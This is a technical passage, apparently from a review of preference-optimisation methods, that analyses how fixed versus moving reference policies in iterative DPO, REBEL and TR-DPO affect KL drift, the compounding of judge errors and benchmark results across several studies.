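After each round, an iterative method updates its sampler and can also update the reference policy. The penalty measures drift from the original fine-tuned model if the reference is *fixed*, but only from the last round's policy if it is *moving*. Over many rounds, this choice affects how far a judge's errors can shift the policy. Dong and colleagues kept the reference fixed, while Lanchantin and colleagues moved it for mathematics but not for user requests.

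### How the rounds add up

Suppose the judge's reward $r$ never changes and training finds the exact optimum in every round. With a fixed reference, the optimum is always $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to one, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Further rounds then change nothing. With a moving reference, every round multiplies the last policy by the same factor again:

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k \exp(r/\beta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_K \propto \pi_0 \exp(K r/\beta).$$

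If every round uses the same reward and is solved exactly, $K$ rounds that each take the previous round's policy as the reference give the same policy as a single round with the penalty cut from $\beta$ to $\beta/K$. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the upper bound on KL divergence from the initial policy rises from $2B/\beta$ to $2BK/\beta$. This bound grows with every round, so it doesn't limit total drift unless something else limits the number of rounds.

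In this example, two responses start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$. The last two columns are for the moving reference.

| Rounds | Better response, fixed reference | Better response, moving reference | KL from last round's policy | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 0.031 | 0.502 |
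| 4 | 73% | 98.2% | 0.012 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 73% | 99.3% | 0.005 | 0.653 |

An engineer who monitors only the KL divergence from the last policy would see it shrink to almost nothing, while the total grows sixfold.

Kim and colleagues derive the formula for $K$ rounds and point out that the policy eventually collapses onto the single response with the highest reward. They therefore advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO.

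With a moving reference, a judge's mistake compounds in the same way as a real difference in quality. In the earlier example, the overrated padded response's share rises from 88% after one round to 98.2% after two and 99.8% after three.

Random errors, by contrast, partly average out with a moving reference. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and each round adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. After 16 rounds, the true gap has contributed 16 and the errors typically about 8. *StaQ* (2025), a paper on general reinforcement learning, questions whether this averaging happens in practice. Successive rounds often reuse the same network and overlapping data, so their errors are correlated. A frozen judge is worse still, because its error on a given response is the same every time.

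*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* shows a consistent preference building up in real models. In each cycle, DPO treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, with the latest model as both the starting point and the reference. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew stronger from cycle to cycle, and in some runs became extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although in one example the average sentence had become very short by the fourth cycle. Restarts mostly removed this effect, but they also reset the reference, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

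### The penalty as a step size

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, chose a moving reference on purpose. Their method, also called REBEL, samples two responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model and minimises

$$\big(\beta h_k - (r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)^2,$$

where $h_k$ is the log-ratio gap between the two responses, measured against the last round's policy. DPO learns only which response is better, while REBEL also learns by how much.

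When each round fits the reward differences perfectly, REBEL is equivalent to mirror descent, a standard optimisation method in which $1/\beta$ acts as a step size. REBEL is meant to maximise expected reward, and the penalty only keeps each step small, so a policy that always gives the best response is a success if the reward is right. Kim and colleagues instead aim for the policy that balances reward against drift from the original model. By that standard, always giving the best response is a failure because the policy loses its variety.

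In practice, a moving reference does not always lead to large total drift. On the Reddit summaries, Gao, Chang and colleagues measured KL divergence from the original model for 2.8-billion-parameter policies:

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO, moving reference | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 27.2 |
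| REBEL | 70.2% | 29.0 |

Offline DPO drifted more than twice as far as either method with a moving reference. Learning rates and the number of updates also limit how far a policy drifts. The comparison concerned optimising a KL-regularised reward, so the online methods may have had a separate penalty on total drift.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran three rounds of REBEL on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generating new responses to all the prompts each time. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 48.3% to 50.0% and then 49.7%, while the Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0. They suspect overfitting to the training prompts, though compounding across rounds would also fit these results.

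### REBEL with a calibrated reward

Kim and colleagues tested the compounding explanation with a modified version of REBEL. It keeps the moving reference but replaces the reward with

$$r - c \log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0},$$

which subtracts part of what the policy has already learned. When $c = \beta$, the exact solution is the same as with a fixed reference. A smaller $c$ lets the policy move further, but total drift still has a limit, because repeated exact rounds settle at the fixed-reference optimum for a penalty of $c$.

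They ran both versions for five rounds, with the same model, prompts and judge as in their general-chat test of DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | REBEL | Calibrated REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.84 | 39.02 |
| 2 | 43.02 | 42.16 |
| 3 | 43.81 | 42.67 |
| 4 | 43.63 | 43.90 |
| 5 | 42.90 | 44.07 |

REBEL peaks in the third round, as Kim and colleagues predicted, and the calibrated version is still improving in the fifth. But REBEL loses only 0.9 points after its peak and ends only 1.2 points behind the calibrated version. The results have no error margins. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of about 0.8 points for similar scores on the same benchmark.

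The first round also indicates how noisy the scores are. In that round, the previous policy is the original model, so the logarithm in the calibration term is zero and the two methods have the same loss. Their scores still differed by 1.8 points, more than the final difference. Either the two runs used different penalties or chance alone can produce a gap this large.

REBEL's penalty also changed between rounds, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and then $10^{-2}$ for the last three rounds. If each round reached the exact solution, the first would provide 99% of the total change in log-odds and the last two would add only 0.02%, so the compounding in the formula can't explain a decline after round three. With a penalty of $10^{-6}$, a reward gap of 0.01 would multiply a response's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$, so the training evidently stopped far short of the exact solution.

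In the same study, on-policy DPO with a fixed reference was still improving after three rounds. This is compatible with the theory but doesn't test it, because the study included no DPO run with a moving reference.

### Moving the reference on purpose

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a moving reference reduces over-optimisation. They work offline, with one pass through a fixed set of preference pairs, and change the reference during training in one of two ways. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A *soft update* happens after every step and mixes the parameters of the two models:

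$$\text{new reference} = \alpha \times \text{policy} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{old reference}.$$

They call the method TR-DPO, after trust-region optimisation, which limits the size of each step.

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that offline DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. As the gap $h$ between them widens, the loss becomes flatter and its gradient shrinks. At $\beta h = 3$, only 5% of the maximum gradient remains, so a policy that has begun to lose probability on both responses gets little gradient to push it back. Copying the policy into the reference sets $h$ to zero for every pair and restores the gradient to 50% of its maximum. They present this explanation as a hypothesis. A reset also renews the pressure on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. With IPO, each reset adds another margin of $1/(2\beta)$, so the total gap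 grows without limit as resets continue.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes a related case for training in stages. Suppose a late stage introduces a preferred response that the original model gives once in a billion samples. By the time the policy gives it once in a hundred, its log ratio is 16. If the rejected response's probability has not changed and $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient has fallen to 17% of its maximum, though the preferred response is still rare. A fixed reference is meant to resist such large changes, so the weaker gradient is a fault only if the preferred response is really better.

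Gorbatovski and colleagues first tried TR-DPO on the small tree problem in which offline DPO had moved probability to sequences outside the data. Over 100 runs, both kinds of update made the preferred sequence more likely and the unseen sequences less likely. They then trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback:

| Starting model and source of pairs | DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after fine-tuning, other models' responses | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
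| Instruct model, its own responses | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The benefit was much smaller when the starting model had written the pairs, although the models also differed. The table probably overstates the benefit of TR-DPO slightly, because the baseline scores came from another group's paper and the values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ were the best of several tried on this benchmark.

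A test on Anthropic's dialogues is more relevant to over-optimisation. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with several values of $\beta$ and measured KL divergence from the original model, even when the reference had moved. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same at low KL divergence. As divergence increased, DPO's scores declined first, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak further from the original model. The moving reference made a given amount of drift less harmful, though it didn't reduce drift.

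TR-DPO with $\beta = 0.03$ drifted as far as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.01$, which agrees surprisingly well with the compounding formula. Training took about 1,256 steps, so a hard update every 512 steps divided it into three stages, and under the formula three stages at 0.03 equal one at 0.01. This may be a coincidence, since no stage reached its exact optimum. The formula also predicts identical policies, but TR-DPO gave better answers and kept both the preferred and rejected responses more likely. Its advantage must therefore come from something the exact theory leaves out, such as the path that training takes when the data don't determine a single solution.

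The best interval between hard updates varied widely. The middle column compares TR-DPO with DPO on 500 dialogue prompts, and the rest were ties.

| Steps between updates | Pythia 2.8B, wins and losses | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | not reported | 26.4 |
| 32 | not reported | 27.7 |
| 64 | 29.6% and 51.0% | 24.3 |
| 128 | 39.8% and 40.0% | 21.7 |
| 256 | 41.0% and 35.0% | 20.3 |
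| 512 | 41.8% and 34.2% | not reported |
| 1,024 | 42.8% and 34.6% | not reported |

Pythia did clearly worse with 19 reference updates in the run than with a fixed reference, whereas Llama did best with 14 updates. Updating the reference more often than every 16 steps made training unstable, as did a soft update with $\alpha = 0.9$. The damage therefore depends on both the number of updates and how far the policy moves between them.

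Soft updates leave almost none of the original model in the reference. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the original model's direct weight is about 0.01% after ten steps. The reference then lags the policy by less than one step on average, so the main limits on drift are the learning rate and the length of the run.

### References between the two extremes

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses a reference that always mixes in the original model. In each round it is proportional to $\pi_k^{\alpha}\, \pi_0^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ gives a fixed reference and $\alpha = 1$ a fully moving one. In the two-response example, the log-odds of the better response approach $1/(1-\alpha)$ instead of growing without limit. Another compromise is to average the parameters of all the policies so far. If this has the same effect as averaging their log-probabilities, the log-odds after $K$ rounds are $1 + \tfrac12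 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, which grow without limit but very slowly.

| Reference for the next round | Better response after 5 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 73% |
| Half original, half last policy | 87% | 88% |
| Average of all policies so far | 91% | slowly approaches 100% |
| One tenth original, nine tenths last policy | 98% | 99.995% |
| Last policy | 99.3% | approaches 100% |

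A small share of the original model is thus enough to set a limit, but the limit can be too loose to matter.

The paper proves that with $\alpha = 1$ and a consistent ranking of responses, IPO moves all probability to the top response. If preferences are circular, the policy can keep oscillating between responses. A smaller $\alpha$, a stronger penalty or a larger share of data from a fixed source reduces both problems. DPO behaves similarly. Simulations with preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt agreed with the theory, but they applied the exact update up to 3,000 times, far more than the three to five rounds of most language-model experiments.

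*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested averaging on a real model. Its reference is a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, including the starting model. The averaging weights are learned from preference pairs with an added entropy term. Without that term, the weights tended to settle on a single checkpoint and the final win rate dropped from 68.4% to 63.0%.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on Anthropic's helpful dialogues. A reward model labelled each new batch, and in most runs they reversed 10% of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

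| Reference | Reversed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average | 10% | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Learned average | 10% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| Last policy | none | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Learned average | none | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

With a moving reference and some labels reversed, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round. It fell by 6.3 points on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on. Without reversed labels, the win rate kept rising on the dialogues, so a moving reference alone was not enough to cause a decline within three rounds.

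The noise also differs from the consistent bias in the compounding example. When 10% of labels are reversed at random, the better response still wins most comparisons if it did before, so the exact optimum still favours that response, but less strongly. The decline may instead come from fitting individual wrong labels, since each round used only about 12,000 training examples. Fu and Xue did not test the original model as a fixed reference, so it's unclear whether averaging helps because it retains some of the original model or for another reason. Averaging brought little benefit when half or more of the labels were reversed.

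### Why short experiments can disagree with the theory

If each round stops short of its optimum, an experiment of only a few rounds could easily miss the difference between a fixed and a moving reference. Suppose each round moves the policy a fifth of the way to that round's optimum in log-odds. In the two-response example, the probability of the better response after three rounds is 62% with a fixed reference and 65% with a moving one. After 20 rounds, the probabilities are 73% and 98%.

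A few rounds may do no harm, even when each round is exact. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ correspond to one at 0.033, which may be a better setting if the original penalty was too strong. Thirty rounds correspond to one at 0.0033, where a judge's errors have much more influence. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for the two models are consistent with this if Llama moved less between updates than Pythia did, but they didn't report how far either model moved in each stage.

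The studies also used different measures. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against total drift from the original model, whereas Kim and colleagues reported REBEL's scores by round, as Fu and Xue did for their method. A moving reference could give higher quality at the same drift but carry the policy past its peak in fewer rounds, in which case it would look better by the first measure and worse by the second.

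Online DPO runs of 20 or more rounds could test this directly, using the same prompts, proxy judge and separate gold judge for fixed and moving references. The fixed-reference runs would need several values of $\beta$, including much smaller ones, because a moving reference weakens the penalty as rounds accumulate. If all the runs follow the same curve of gold win rate against KL divergence from the original model, moving the reference is only another way to lower $\beta$. A higher curve for the moving reference would mean resets improve the optimisation itself, as they appeared to do offline.
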